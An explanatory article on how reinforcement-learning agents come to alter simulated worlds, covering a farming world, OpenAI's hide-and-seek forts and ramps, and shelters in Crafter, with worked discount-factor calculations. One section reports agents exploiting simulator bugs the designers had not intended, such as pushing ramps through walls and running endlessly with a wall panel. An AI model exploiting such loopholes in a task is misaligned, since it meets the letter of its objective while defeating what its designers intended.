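# How learned agents come to alter their simulated worlds

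## What it means for a learned agent to alter its world

A learned agent is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training or simulated evolution rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers mostly study such agents in simulated worlds, and in some of those worlds the agents come to change their surroundings. They wall off rooms, dig, plant crops, clean rivers or rework the ground, usually because the change brings them food, safety or some other benefit later.

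One example is a small farming world, a grid of 30 by 30 squares with a pool in the middle. In winter, when the plants have died and only seeds remain, an agent picks up water from the pool, walks a few squares and puts the water down. A seed sprouts there in summer, the plant grows, and the agent eats it. The agent gets no reward for carrying the water until it eats the plant, which is worth more the longer its ground has stayed wet.

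Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues built this world for *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), a study of how farming begins. Before training, the agents affected the crop so little that it rose and fell with the seasons much as it did on an empty map. The watering appeared during training, although nobody programmed the agents to do it or gave them a specific reward for it.

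Environment modification means a lasting change an agent makes to the state of its world, outside its own body and inventory, that affects what can happen later. For example, water counts once it is on the soil but not while it is in the agent's inventory. How small a change can count is a matter of judgement, as it is in biology. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) acknowledge in *An introduction to niche construction theory* that, strictly, everything an organism does changes its environment to some degree, and they leave the researcher to judge whether a change is large and durable enough to matter.

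Emergent behaviour is behaviour that appears through training or evolution and that no reward term, demonstration or script specifies. Watering is emergent in the farming world because only the harvest earns reward.

### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase the total reward it collects. At each time step the world is in some state, which in the farming world means the position of every agent, plant, seed and patch of wet ground. The agent observes part of that state: an area of 11 by 11 squares around itself, its own inventory and the time of the season. It then takes an action, such as moving one square or harvesting a plant. The world enters a new state, and the agent receives a single number as its reward.

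An agent's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what it observes to what it does. An episode is one run of the world, from a reset to its end, and lasts 1,024 steps in the farming world.

The network starts with random numbers, so the agent's first actions are random. After each batch of experience, the learning algorithm makes actions that led to more reward than usual more likely and the rest less likely. Hamon and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The algorithm gets no signal identifying which earlier actions led to a given reward. The water and the meal may be dozens of steps apart, and the algorithm can link them only through the statistics of many episodes.

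The quantity that training tries to increase is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with a reward now. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) uses γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also explains that discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ.

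The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), makes it easier to see how far ahead a given γ reaches. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual rule of thumb, by which γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps, after which the remaining rewards add very little. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this horizon is proportional to the number of steps in which a reward loses half its value, which is about 69 at γ = 0.99. The designer picks γ before training starts, so a high value reflects the designer's choice rather than patience on the agent's part.

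### When building pays

Suppose an agent can live off wild food, which yields a reward of f per step forever. It could instead build something, such as a field or a dam, that yields nothing for k steps and then y per step forever. Which policy has the higher return?

The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so foraging is worth f/(1 − γ). The builder collects the same kind of endless series, with y in place of f, but it starts k steps late, and every term therefore shrinks by a factor of γᵏ. Building is worth γᵏy/(1 − γ). The common denominator cancels, and building wins when

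γᵏ · y > f.

If f = 1, y = 3 and k = 100, going 100 steps without food triples the amount the agent gets afterward. The table below shows the comparison for three discount factors.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | γ¹⁰⁰ × 3, to compare with f = 1 | Longest building time that still pays (steps) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.40 | 54 | Forage |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.10 | 109 | Build, by a narrow margin |
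| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.71 | 1,098 | Build |

The three rows differ only in the discount factor, and the best policy changes at about γ = 0.989. At γ = 0.98, never building is therefore the best policy by the measure the designers gave the agent. Better wild food makes building less worthwhile, as a lower γ does. At γ = 0.999, foraging becomes the better choice once it yields more than 2.71 per step.

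Most of the complications that simulated worlds add make building harder to justify. Episodes end, and without discounting, the builder in this example needs an episode of more than 150 steps to recover what it gave up. At γ = 0.99, it needs about 300. Structures also wear out. If the yield of 3 shrinks by 1% at every step, and the agent goes back to foraging once the yield drops below 1, building returns about 984, compared with 1,000 for foraging, even at γ = 0.999. Building is then worthwhile only if repairs take little effort.

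Other agents matter too, because y covers only what the builder collects. A free rider is an agent that benefits from a shared improvement without contributing to it. If free riders eat two thirds of the crop, y falls from 3 to 1, and the investment is not worthwhile at any discount factor below 1.

The farming experiment agrees with the inequality in direction. Hamon and colleagues varied the discount factor and the growth of wild food, and farming took hold only where the discount factor was high and wild food was scarce. The agreement is loose, however, because they think that farming could have brought higher rewards even where wild food was plentiful, but that the agents there hardly ever discovered it.

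### Why agents seldom find it

An alteration that would earn a high reward may never appear. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens actions that the agent has already tried, so somebody or something must first produce the rewarding sequence of actions. When the reward comes only at the end of the sequence, the agent rarely completes it by chance.

Suppose an agent has ten actions to choose from and must take five particular ones in a row, in the right order. A random policy picks each correct action with probability 1/10, and the whole sequence with probability (1/10)⁵, or once in 100,000 attempts. If each correct action brought its own small reward, the agent could learn the actions one at a time, in about ten tries each, or about fifty in all.

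Computers are fast enough to find a one-in-100,000 sequence by chance. A five-step sequence can begin at 996 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, so about one random episode in a hundred would contain it. A training run of a million episodes, the number that Hamon and colleagues used, would contain it about 10,000 times. Random search works poorly for longer sequences, because each further action makes the sequence ten times rarer. A ten-step sequence would turn up in roughly one such training run out of ten.

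Even these figures are generous, because the policy does not stay random. An agent that has learned to gather wild food tries other things less and less. Hamon and colleagues suggest that farming fails when food is plentiful because foraging is a local optimum, a policy that does better than any small variation on it but worse than some quite different policy. For example, an agent that stops foraging to carry water and then wanders away has only lost food. To slow the agent's loss of variety, the experimenters added a bonus to the training objective that keeps the policy somewhat unpredictable.

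In *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difficulty with the example of a robot in a room of nine squares. The robot has to leave the room with the lights off, and the lights stay off only while something presses a switch. A box stands in front of the door. The solution is to push the box onto the switch, but the robot initially knows only how to push boxes to empty squares. A learning robot might push the box around until it happened to land on the switch, but Gizzi and colleagues warn that this approach can require a prohibitive amount of computation in larger worlds.

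Learning to alter the world therefore depends heavily on whether a partial alteration brings some benefit. In the farming world it does, because a single accidental watering makes a plant slightly more nourishing, which gives learning something to build on. An unfinished wall may bring no benefit, because a gap could let everyone through.

### Where the pressure comes from

Both the inequality and the search for a profitable sequence require some measure by which an altered world is better than an unaltered one. In the cases below, that measure comes from an external reward, an intrinsic reward or natural selection.

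An outside reward is a score that the designers attach to events in the world, such as eating or winning a game. Agents then alter the world only as a means of raising the score. This is the most familiar arrangement, and the easiest in which to check a claim of emergence, because anyone can read the reward function and see whether it includes the alteration.

An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience rather than from an external task score. One kind is higher when the agent encounters something new. Another, empowerment, measures in bits how much the agent's choices can influence its future states. An agent trained on such a reward may build things even when building doesn't help it get food or win.

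Natural selection needs no reward. Some individuals leave more offspring than others, and whatever behaviour helped them do so becomes more common. Delay is still a disadvantage, because an animal may die before it finishes building. Murphy interprets the discount factor as a chance of survival. On that interpretation, an animal with a 1% risk of death at every step has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred steps of building, the same figure that γ = 0.99 gives in the farming calculation.

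Niche construction is biologists' term for organisms changing their surroundings in ways that alter the selection pressures on them. The standard example is the beaver, whose dam holds back a pond that protects it from predators and stores its winter food. Laland and colleagues note that a dam modifies selection on many beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease, for as long as the dam, lake and lodge persist, which is often longer than the lives of the beavers that built them. Besides genes, later generations therefore receive an altered landscape, which niche construction theorists call ecological inheritance.

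For Laland and colleagues, niche construction requires an organism to significantly modify its environment, and the modification must influence selection on that organism or another. Whether a population has evolved in response is a separate question that needs its own evidence. The activity also need not be an adaptation. For example, certain desert snails eat lichens that grow inside rock, and this produces soil that an ecosystem depends on.

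Biologists accept the facts about beavers and snails but disagree about the standing of niche construction theory. In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, sceptics and one advocate jointly appraise the theory and agree that standard evolutionary theory already recognises that organisms modify their environments. The sceptics see no prediction that standard theory could not also make. The advocate replies that a framework should be judged by the predictions it leads people to make in practice. The dispute does not affect the study of simulated agents, which uses "niche construction" only as a description.

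Selection does not always favour agents that improve their world. In *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulate individuals with a gene that sets how much each one raises or lowers the quality of the niche where it reproduces. Half of the accumulated change carries over to the next generation. Raising the quality lets the niche hold more individuals but may also attract competitors, while lowering it can keep rivals away. Some populations degraded niches for long periods until the niches became uninhabitable, then left and returned when the damage had faded. When the whole world was a single niche, the changes became too erratic for the population to adapt to, and mass extinctions followed.

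Many reinforcement-learning worlds lack this kind of inheritance. The farming world resets after every episode, with agents and plants in new random positions, so the watered fields disappear and only the policy, including any habit of watering, carries over. If the agents also do not reproduce, they have no selection pressure to alter, and "niche construction" applies to them only by analogy.

### Actions supplied and uses discovered

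Designers always choose the actions available to an agent. In the farming world, an agent can move, pick up water or a seed, drop what it carries, harvest, and protect the squares around it. Hamon and colleagues wrote that list, as well as the rule by which water feeds plants. Gizzi and colleagues observe that this is normal in machine learning, where the set of actions a learner may explore is limited from the start and often cannot grow.

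Emergence therefore concerns how agents use the actions they have. In the farming world, agents learned through training what to carry, where to drop it and in which season, and an observer would call the combination watering a crop. The further the supplied actions are from the result, the more an agent has to discover. An agent with a "build shelter" action that produced a finished shelter would only have to discover when and where to use it, while an agent that can only push boxes also has to discover how to position them and in what order. Whether a behavior is emergent also depends on the reward function. If a designer rewarded an agent for every wet square, the agent would also learn to water, but that watering would not be emergent by the definition above.

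A change to the world can meet the definition even if the researchers expected it. Hamon and colleagues expected that scarce wild food and a high discount factor would favour farming, and they set up the competition between plants so that the nourishing crop would lose to a weed unless agents intervened. Farming could be worthwhile in this world by design, but the agents still had to learn how to do it.

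## Forts and ramps in the hide-and-seek experiment

In hide-and-seek, whether an alteration is worthwhile depends on the opponents, rather than on the seasons and competing plants as in the farming world. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents against each other at OpenAI. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to put the ramps out of use. Researchers were still returning to the experiment in 2026.

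### The game

The world is a flat play area in MuJoCo, a program that simulates how solid bodies move and collide. It contains ramps, boxes (some long enough to serve as wall panels), and immovable walls and rooms whose layout changes each episode. A small team of hiders plays against a small team of seekers.

An agent can push itself in any direction, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so seekers cannot pull apart a barricade of boxes that the hiders have locked.

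An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 (40%) are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. After that, the hiders receive +1 for each step when all of them are out of the seekers' sight, and −1 for each step when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. The only other reward term is a penalty for going too far outside the play area, so no agent earns anything for touching, moving or locking an object.

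In the inequality γᵏ · y > f, f stands for what an agent gives up while it builds. Under these rules, f is zero during the preparation phase. The hiders' main alternative to building is to spend that time running away. Over the remaining 144 steps, a team that stays hidden throughout collects 144 points before discounting, and a team that is always in view loses 144.

Half-finished work can also help the hiders, because the score depends on visibility at each step. If a box happens to block the seekers' view for ten steps, the hiders gain a point on each of those steps instead of losing one, a difference of 20 points. Learning can start from such accidents, much as the farming agents could start from a single accidental watering.

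Free riders matter less than they do in a shared field because the whole team receives the same reward. A hider that builds the fort alone gets the full benefit, and an idle teammate doesn't reduce it. The idle teammate must still get inside, since one visible hider lowers the whole team's reward.

### How the agents trained

The agents learned through self-play, playing against copies of themselves so that they always met opponents of about their own ability. They trained with PPO, the algorithm that Hamon and colleagues later used for farming. All the agents shared one network, but each acted only on what it could see and remember. Agents with separate networks also went through every stage but needed more games.

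An agent perceives the world as a list of objects with positions and velocities. The list leaves out anything behind a wall or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. The agent's network uses attention, a mechanism that weighs how relevant each listed object is to the others, and a memory that carries information from step to step. A second network, used only during training, estimates future reward to help the algorithm determine which actions were good. This network also has access to the hidden objects and agents.

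The network was small by today's standards, with 1.6 million parameters, but it required a great deal of training. Baker and colleagues report that the default set-up needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach the fourth of six stages. This took 34 hours on a large distributed computing system.

Reward is a poor guide to progress in a game where one team's gain is the other's loss, because the score can stay the same while both teams improve. The researchers therefore measured how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents had locked by the end of the preparation phase and of the episode. They plotted the results for three separate training runs.

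### Six strategies in order

The table lists the strategies in the order they appeared. Its episode counts are running totals of the approximate intervals in the paper. By this count, ramp locking appeared at about 110 million episodes, but the measured figure for the default set-up is 132.3 million.

| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training | Change to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start | None that matters |
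| Fort building | Hiders | About 25 million | Locked boxes close doorways or form a shelter |
| Ramp use | Seekers | About 100 million | A ramp stands against the fort |
| Ramp locking | Hiders | About 110 million | Locked ramps stand at the edge of the play area |
| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million | A box travels from a locked ramp to the fort |
| Locking the boxes | Hiders | Later still | No loose box remains outside the fort |

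At first, the agents move at random. A seeker scores when it happens to keep a hider in view, so the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run. Neither team has much use for the objects yet. Once the seekers chase well, hiders can no longer reliably stay hidden by running, and a barrier that blocks both movement and sight becomes valuable.

The hiders build forts by dragging boxes together or against existing walls and locking them. Locking matters as much as dragging, because a seeker could pull a loose box out of a doorway. Once a fort is finished, chasing earns the seekers nothing, and they lose a point at nearly every step.

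Seekers had no reason to use the ramps until the forts appeared. To get into a fort, a seeker has to drag a ramp across the play area, leave it against the correct wall and run up it. The seeker may get no reward until it can see over the top. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn this.

*AutoDIME* (2022), a study of how to automatically design worlds for several agents, used a smaller version of the game. It notes that a larger play area slows such discoveries because an agent is less likely to move an object in a useful way by chance.

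**Ramp locking.** The hiders needed only about 10 million more episodes to learn to counter the seekers' use of ramps. They already knew how to drag and lock objects, and only had to do the same with the ramps. During the preparation phase, they take the ramps to the edge of the play area, lock them there and then build their fort. The ramps are useless to the hiders, who move them only to keep the seekers from using them.

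**Box surfing.** After a further 270 million episodes, the seekers learned to use the locked ramps where they stood, which Baker and colleagues had not expected. A seeker brings a box to a ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the fort. This works because an agent's movement action applies a force to its own body even when it is off the ground. If the agent also grabs the box beneath it, the box moves too.

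A locked ramp cannot move, but an agent can still climb it, so the hiders' defence had left the seekers a way to climb. The long delay is not surprising, because the trick requires several actions in the right order and no single action brings a seeker closer to seeing a hider.

The seekers could surf on any loose box, so before building their fort, the hiders began locking all the boxes they did not need. This left the seekers with no object to move.

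### Building driven by an opponent

The researchers call this sequence an autocurriculum, meaning a series of new challenges that learning agents create for one another. Ramps came after forts because of what each team could already do, not because a person had arranged the tasks from easy to hard, as in an ordinary curriculum.

An autocurriculum can free agents from a local optimum like the one that may have kept some of the farming agents foraging. A lone agent may stay at such an optimum indefinitely, but in hide-and-seek the opponents remove it. Once the seekers can climb, an ordinary fort no longer protects the hiders, and actions that used to earn nothing, such as dragging a ramp away, begin to earn points.

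*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes this as "exploration by exploitation". Each agent only pursues whatever currently brings more reward, but it explores widely because the other agents keep changing what that is. In theory this could produce innovations without end, but it is limited by the strategies the world allows and by how much the agents can learn.

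Competition in hide-and-seek reaches its limit when the hiders lock every ramp and spare box. The seekers then have few moves left, and the published sequence stops there. OpenAI suggested in its post on the experiment that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". Six stages in a world of boxes and ramps are weak evidence for so large a forecast, but they do show that competition can lead a population of agents through several kinds of building that none of them would have had a reason to try at the beginning.

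The hiders' fort building only partly resembles niche construction. The world resets after each episode, so forts do not last from one game to the next. The seekers do keep their skill at getting into forts, and that skill changes which forts are worth building. The hiders therefore alter the conditions of their own later learning, but through their opponents' policies rather than a lasting landscape.

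### How much scale and variety it took

The stages that agents reach depend on the batch size, which is the amount of experience used for each update to the network. The default batch contained 64,000 chunks of ten steps each, about as much experience as a single agent gets from 2,700 complete games. OpenAI reports that runs with batches of 32,000 chunks or more needed roughly the same number of episodes to reach ramp locking, and that the larger of these batches mainly saved time. Runs with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 chunks did not reach ramp locking within the allowed number of episodes.

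One possible reason is that small batches often contain no rare successes. A batch of 8,000 chunks equals about 330 games. If a seeker gets over a wall once in a thousand games, the default batch will contain two or three examples on average, while about seven in ten of the small batches will contain none. Most of the network's updates then come only from games in which the ramp made no difference.

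The layout of walls and the number and position of objects changed between episodes, and fewer of the stages appeared when Baker and colleagues reduced this variation. In some of these runs the hiders learned a cruder strategy, running away while holding a box in front of them as a shield. This barely modifies the environment, because the box protects a hider only while the hider carries it. A plausible explanation is that one narrow trick can work in every game when the layout is fixed, whereas changing layouts favour a general habit of closing whatever gaps there are.

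Seemingly minor rules also had large effects. The number of games needed rose sharply when the researchers lowered the minimum number of long boxes, or when they gave each agent its own lock in place of the shared team lock. A working fort is easier to find by chance with long boxes, which close a gap with fewer pieces, and with a shared lock, which lets one hider rearrange what another has locked.

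The researchers also added food to the world in three variants, so that agents could compete for a resource as well as for concealment. The paper reports that tool use emerged in its alternative games too, which suggests that building does not depend on the particular reward for staying out of sight. However, agents in the food variants still competed with each other, so these variants do not show whether agents with food and no rivals would build anything.

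### Curiosity as an alternative, and the transfer tests

To find out what competition contributed, the researchers trained other agents in the same simulated world with an intrinsic reward, which needs no opponent. One version counted how often an agent had visited each state and rewarded it for reaching rare ones. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, the agents pushed boxes around, since every new arrangement earned a reward. When the count covered everything the agents could observe, they interacted with the boxes less because they had many easier ways to find something new.

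OpenAI describes the resulting movement as undirected and concludes that competition is the more promising way to produce skills that people would recognise. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a reward for novelty did not produce shelters in this world. There was little reason to expect shelters, because an agent that is alone has nobody to hide from and so has no use for one.

A separate set of tests examined whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere. The researchers took the trained network, continued its training on a new task and compared it with a network that had trained on novelty and with one that started from random numbers. There were five tasks:

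- *Object counting*: watch boxes slide out of sight and report how many went to one side.
- *Lock and return*: find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point.
- *Sequential lock*: lock several boxes in an order that the agent has to discover.
- *Construction from a blueprint*: move boxes onto marked spots.
- *Shelter construction*: build a shelter around a cylinder.

The hide-and-seek network did slightly better than both alternatives on lock and return, sequential lock and the blueprint task. It did slightly worse than the novelty network at counting. On shelter construction, it reached the same final score as the network that started from random numbers but learned a little more slowly.

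That last result is the most informative for a study of building, because the task closely resembles what the hiders had practised over many millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were tied to the circumstances in which the agents learned them. They think the tasks with better results reused what the network had learned about perceiving objects, while shelter construction would have required it to reuse its building skills. The hiders' forts are therefore poor evidence of a general idea of shelter. The network had learned to place boxes when seekers were about to come, and little of that ability transferred to enclosing a cylinder.

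### Unintended uses of the world

Some of the strategies relied on physics that the designers had not thought through. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount three cases from this experiment in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning.

Besides box surfing, the agents found two other ways to exploit the simulation. The earliest builds had no boundary around the play area, so hiders used their head start to grab a wall panel and run backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They always won. The designers then enclosed the area and added the penalty for leaving it. Later, hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, the simulator let it pass through the wall, where the seekers could no longer reach it.

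Dharna and colleagues distinguish such exploits from cases in which an agent exploits a badly written reward. The reward in hide-and-seek was accurate, since the runaway hiders really were hidden. The problem was that the simulated world allowed behavior the designers had tacitly ruled out. A person playing hide-and-seek would not run forever, even if no written rule forbade it.

The learning algorithm cannot distinguish between using an action the designers supplied and exploiting an error in the simulator. Hiders can lock a ramp at the edge of the play area, or they can force it through the wall using an error in how MuJoCo handles contact between solid bodies. Both have the same purpose and almost the same effect on the seekers. If anything, forcing the ramp out changes the environment more thoroughly, because the ramp is gone for the rest of the episode.

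The designers' reactions also shaped the published sequence. They changed the world to prevent endless running but left box surfing in, and it became the fifth stage. If they had decided differently about either behavior, the list would have been different. The six stages therefore show what the agents discovered in a world that people had already repaired in response to earlier discoveries.

### How far the claim of emergence holds

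Nothing in the reward refers to boxes, ramps or locks, and the agents had no demonstrations to copy, so all six strategies count as emergent behaviour. OpenAI says it did not know beforehand that some of them were possible in the simulated world.

The designers nevertheless contributed a good deal. They let agents lock an object in place with a single action and prevented the other team from unlocking it. They put panel-shaped boxes near rooms with openings. They also gave the hiders 96 steps without danger, which OpenAI describes as a chance for them "to run away or change their environment". The researchers clearly hoped to see forts, among other things. Training took much longer under a different locking rule, which shows how much the agents relied on this help.

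The strategies differ in how much the agents had to discover for themselves. Locking a box takes one action, but closing a room requires the hiders to put several boxes in the right places before time runs out, and those places change with every layout. To remove the ramps, the hiders must spend scarce preparation time on objects that are not part of the fort. Box surfing is the furthest from anything the agents were given, since it combines a ramp that the hiders had disabled with a property of the movement action that nobody had meant to be useful.

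The paper makes the stronger claim that the hiders "intentionally modify their environment". Measurements of how far boxes move and how many are locked cannot establish intention, and the transfer results give some reason for caution. Settling the question would require tests that distinguish purpose from by-product, such as removing the benefit of the fort and observing whether the hiders still build it.

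### Replications and a successor with pretrained agents

Two later studies reproduced the first four stages. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) built an open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning and tested it on the original game. Their agents matched OpenAI's solution three to five times faster, depending on the hardware. Using more than 15,000 processor cores, the system also solved a harder version of the game.

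Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, instead reduced the amount of experience the agents needed. Their method starts some games from positions the agents have visited before, most often those where the network's estimate of future reward is uncertain or changing quickly. In a simpler version of the world, with a single room in one corner of the play area, the agents went through all four stages with half the samples that ordinary self-play needed.

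A game of repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which the first player scores only by winning every round, illustrates the advantage of choosing where training starts. Playing at random, that player wins ten rounds in a row about once in 59,000 attempts. If training can begin at the last round, the player learns that round first, then the one before it, and the training needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of tripling with each one. In hide-and-seek, the method favoured starting positions with a hider already close to a box while the agents were learning to build forts. This suggests that much of the original training time was spent waiting for hiders to be in the right place, and less on learning what to do there.

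These replications are not fully independent, because Yi Wu, one of the original researchers, co-authored both. They also stop at ramp locking, so the evidence for box surfing and the defence against it still comes mainly from OpenAI's own runs.

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS group, revisits the game with models pretrained on vast amounts of human-made data. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Each sees only images from its own position and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the model in each role reviews what happened and writes down lessons for the next round.

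The hiders were building shelters out of panels by round 4, within 20 games, compared with about 25 million games in 2019. The seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by round 10, within 50 games, compared with about 100 million in 2019. In one game, a seeker's jump fell short, and the seeker moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

The report's summary presents the contrast as a large gain in learning efficiency, but its discussion warns against comparing the numbers directly. The 2019 agents began with random networks and had to discover that a ramp could be useful at all. The pretrained agents already had general knowledge of tools and mainly had to work out from images how to use these particular ones. The result also comes from a single recorded run. It is weaker evidence of emergence than the original result, because human writing often describes barricades and ramps, and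 the models' training data may well have included accounts of the 2019 experiment itself.

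## Shelters, tunnels and planted food in Crafter

The hiders in hide-and-seek built forts because other agents were learning to find them. Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that resembles a simplified Minecraft, has only one learning agent. It builds because of darkness, monsters and hunger, which stay the same throughout training. Hafner (2021) introduced the game in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* and reported that an agent trained on its reward dug tunnels, bridged lakes, shut itself in caves and kept plantations.

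### The world and its hazards

Every episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 squares, with grassland, forests, lakes, and mountains that contain caves, ores and lava. The agent sees an area nine squares wide and seven high, with its inventory shown underneath. It has up to nine points of health, and levels of food, water and rest that fall over time. When one of these levels reaches zero, the agent starts to lose health. An episode ends when the agent runs out of health, walks into lava or reaches 10,000 steps.

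Zombies live on the grassland, and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. At night more zombies appear and the agent sees less. The agent also has to sleep, and attacks do more damage while it sleeps (Park, Cho and Ahn, *CrafterDojo*, 2025). Hafner made the nights dangerous on purpose and expected agents to have trouble surviving them without a shelter such as a cave.

The agent has 17 actions. Four move it, one puts it to sleep, one does nothing and six make tools. Another four place a stone, a table, a furnace or a sapling on the square in front of the agent. The remaining action, "do", applies to whatever the agent is facing, so it can dig out stone, drink water, attack a zombie or eat a ripe plant. Digging stone requires a pickaxe, and making a pickaxe requires wood and a nearby table.

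Each action changes only one square, so the agent has to discover how to build anything larger. To cross a lake, for example, it can place a stone on the water and dig the stone out again, which leaves ground it can walk on. In a mountain, it can dig a chamber with rock on most sides and close the entrance with a stone.

The original game is slow. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote it for graphics processors as Craftax-Classic, which runs about 250 times faster. A billion steps of training take less than an hour on one processor, whereas Hafner's standard test allows a million steps in total. The rules are almost the same, but Craftax-Classic limits the number of creatures and tracks at most ten growing plants. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 described below use this version.

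### The 22 achievements and the score

An agent earns a reward of +1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode. Seven are for collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, a diamond, a sapling and a drink of water, and six are for making tools. Four are for placing a stone, a table, a furnace and a sapling. The other five are for defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, eating a cow, eating a ripe plant and waking up after sleep. The agent also loses 0.1 for each point of health it loses and gains 0.1 for each point it recovers.

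Researchers report the return, which is the total reward and often appears as a percentage of the maximum of 22, and a separate score:

Score = exp[(1/22) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives more weight to rare achievements. If an agent goes from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of episodes, 1 + Score rises by 3.2%. Raising the success rate for wood from 90% to 95% increases it by only 0.24%.

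Neither measure shows whether an agent has built a shelter. An agent earns a point for the first stone it places, wherever it puts it, and nothing for later stones that complete a wall around it. The achievement for waking up doesn't require a safe place to sleep either, since Hafner's randomly acting agents unlocked it in 93.6% of episodes.

The point for the first stone may still help agents learn to build, because it gives them a reason to practise placing stones. A single stone can then be useful before the agent can build a complete enclosure. For example, it can block an arrow, which in the larger game that Matthews and colleagues built on top of Crafter would reduce health by two points and reward by 0.2. However, the point may not be essential, since *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built houses at night without the game's reward.

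### What the agents built

Hafner's evidence for larger structures comes from DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a model of the world and uses it to train a policy. Hafner trained it for 50 million steps, fifty times the standard budget, and examined its behaviour qualitatively. The agent built tunnel systems and bridges, and dug through walls to surprise skeletons from the side. It hid in caves at night, and also dug its own and closed the entrances with stones. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit.

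Hafner published a video of these behaviours but no counts, so we don't know how often the agent closed its cave at night. The word "sometimes" for the plantations suggests that they were not routine.

Park and colleagues trained their agents for much longer, 10 billion steps in Craftax-Classic, using PPO with a memory. They show one agent that builds a shelter on water when its energy is low and sleeps there, away from the monsters. They also show an agent that extends the ground across water and one that blocks an arrow with a stone. These are selected images, and the researchers subtracted 10 points from the game's usual reward whenever an agent died.

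The same project offers indirect evidence of how often agents built shelters. Park and colleagues wrote 15 rules that automatically label short clips of play, including one for placing an object to build a shelter. The rules produced about 67 million labelled clips from 20,000 recorded episodes, and the researchers kept about 1.2 million, spread evenly over the rules. This implies about 80,000 shelter clips, or an average of four per episode, if the selection contained no duplicates. These agents probably built shelters often, although one shelter may produce several clips and the label does not show why an agent placed the stone.

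| Change to the world | Direct reward | Agent and training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stone, table, furnace or sapling | +1 each, once per episode | Several algorithms, from 1 million steps | Measured success rates |
| Tunnels and closed caves | None beyond the first stone | DreamerV2, 50 million steps | Qualitative description and video |
| Shelters on water | None beyond the first stone | PPO with memory, 10 billion steps, death penalty | Selected images and automatic labels |
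| Bridges and paths over water | None beyond the first stone | Both of the agents above | Qualitative description, selected images and automatic labels |
| Defended plantations | +1 for the first sapling and +1 for the first ripe plant eaten | DreamerV2, 50 million steps | Qualitative description and video |

The enclosures and bridges count as emergent behaviour. Park and colleagues also trained models to imitate the recorded episodes, but a shelter built by one of those models would not be emergent in the same sense, because the recordings already contain shelters.

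### Why an enclosure raises the expected return

Suppose that night is falling and an agent needs 100 steps of sleep. If it survives, it can expect further achievements worth 2 points, discounted to the moment it wakes. It has a 60% chance of surviving in the open. If it spends five steps closing a cave first, its chance rises to 95%. These survival rates are invented for illustration. With γ = 0.99, the two options are worth:

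- *Sleep in the open*: 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.60 × 2 ≈ 0.44
- *Close the cave, then sleep*: 0.99¹⁰⁵ × 0.95 × 2 ≈ 0.66

The enclosure raises the expected return by half, although none of its stones earns a reward. A five-step delay reduces the value of later rewards by only about 5%, so closing the cave would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of survival from 60% to 64%. Counting the penalty for lost health would add a little to the enclosure's advantage, but even a death from full health reduces the total reward by at most 0.9.

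The result depends on the agent having 2 points left to earn. An agent that has unlocked everything it can has almost no future reward to lose, and the game's reward may then favour an early death. For example, in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO on the standard reward for 10 billion steps and then recorded 10,000 episodes. The agent ended 69% of them by walking into lava.

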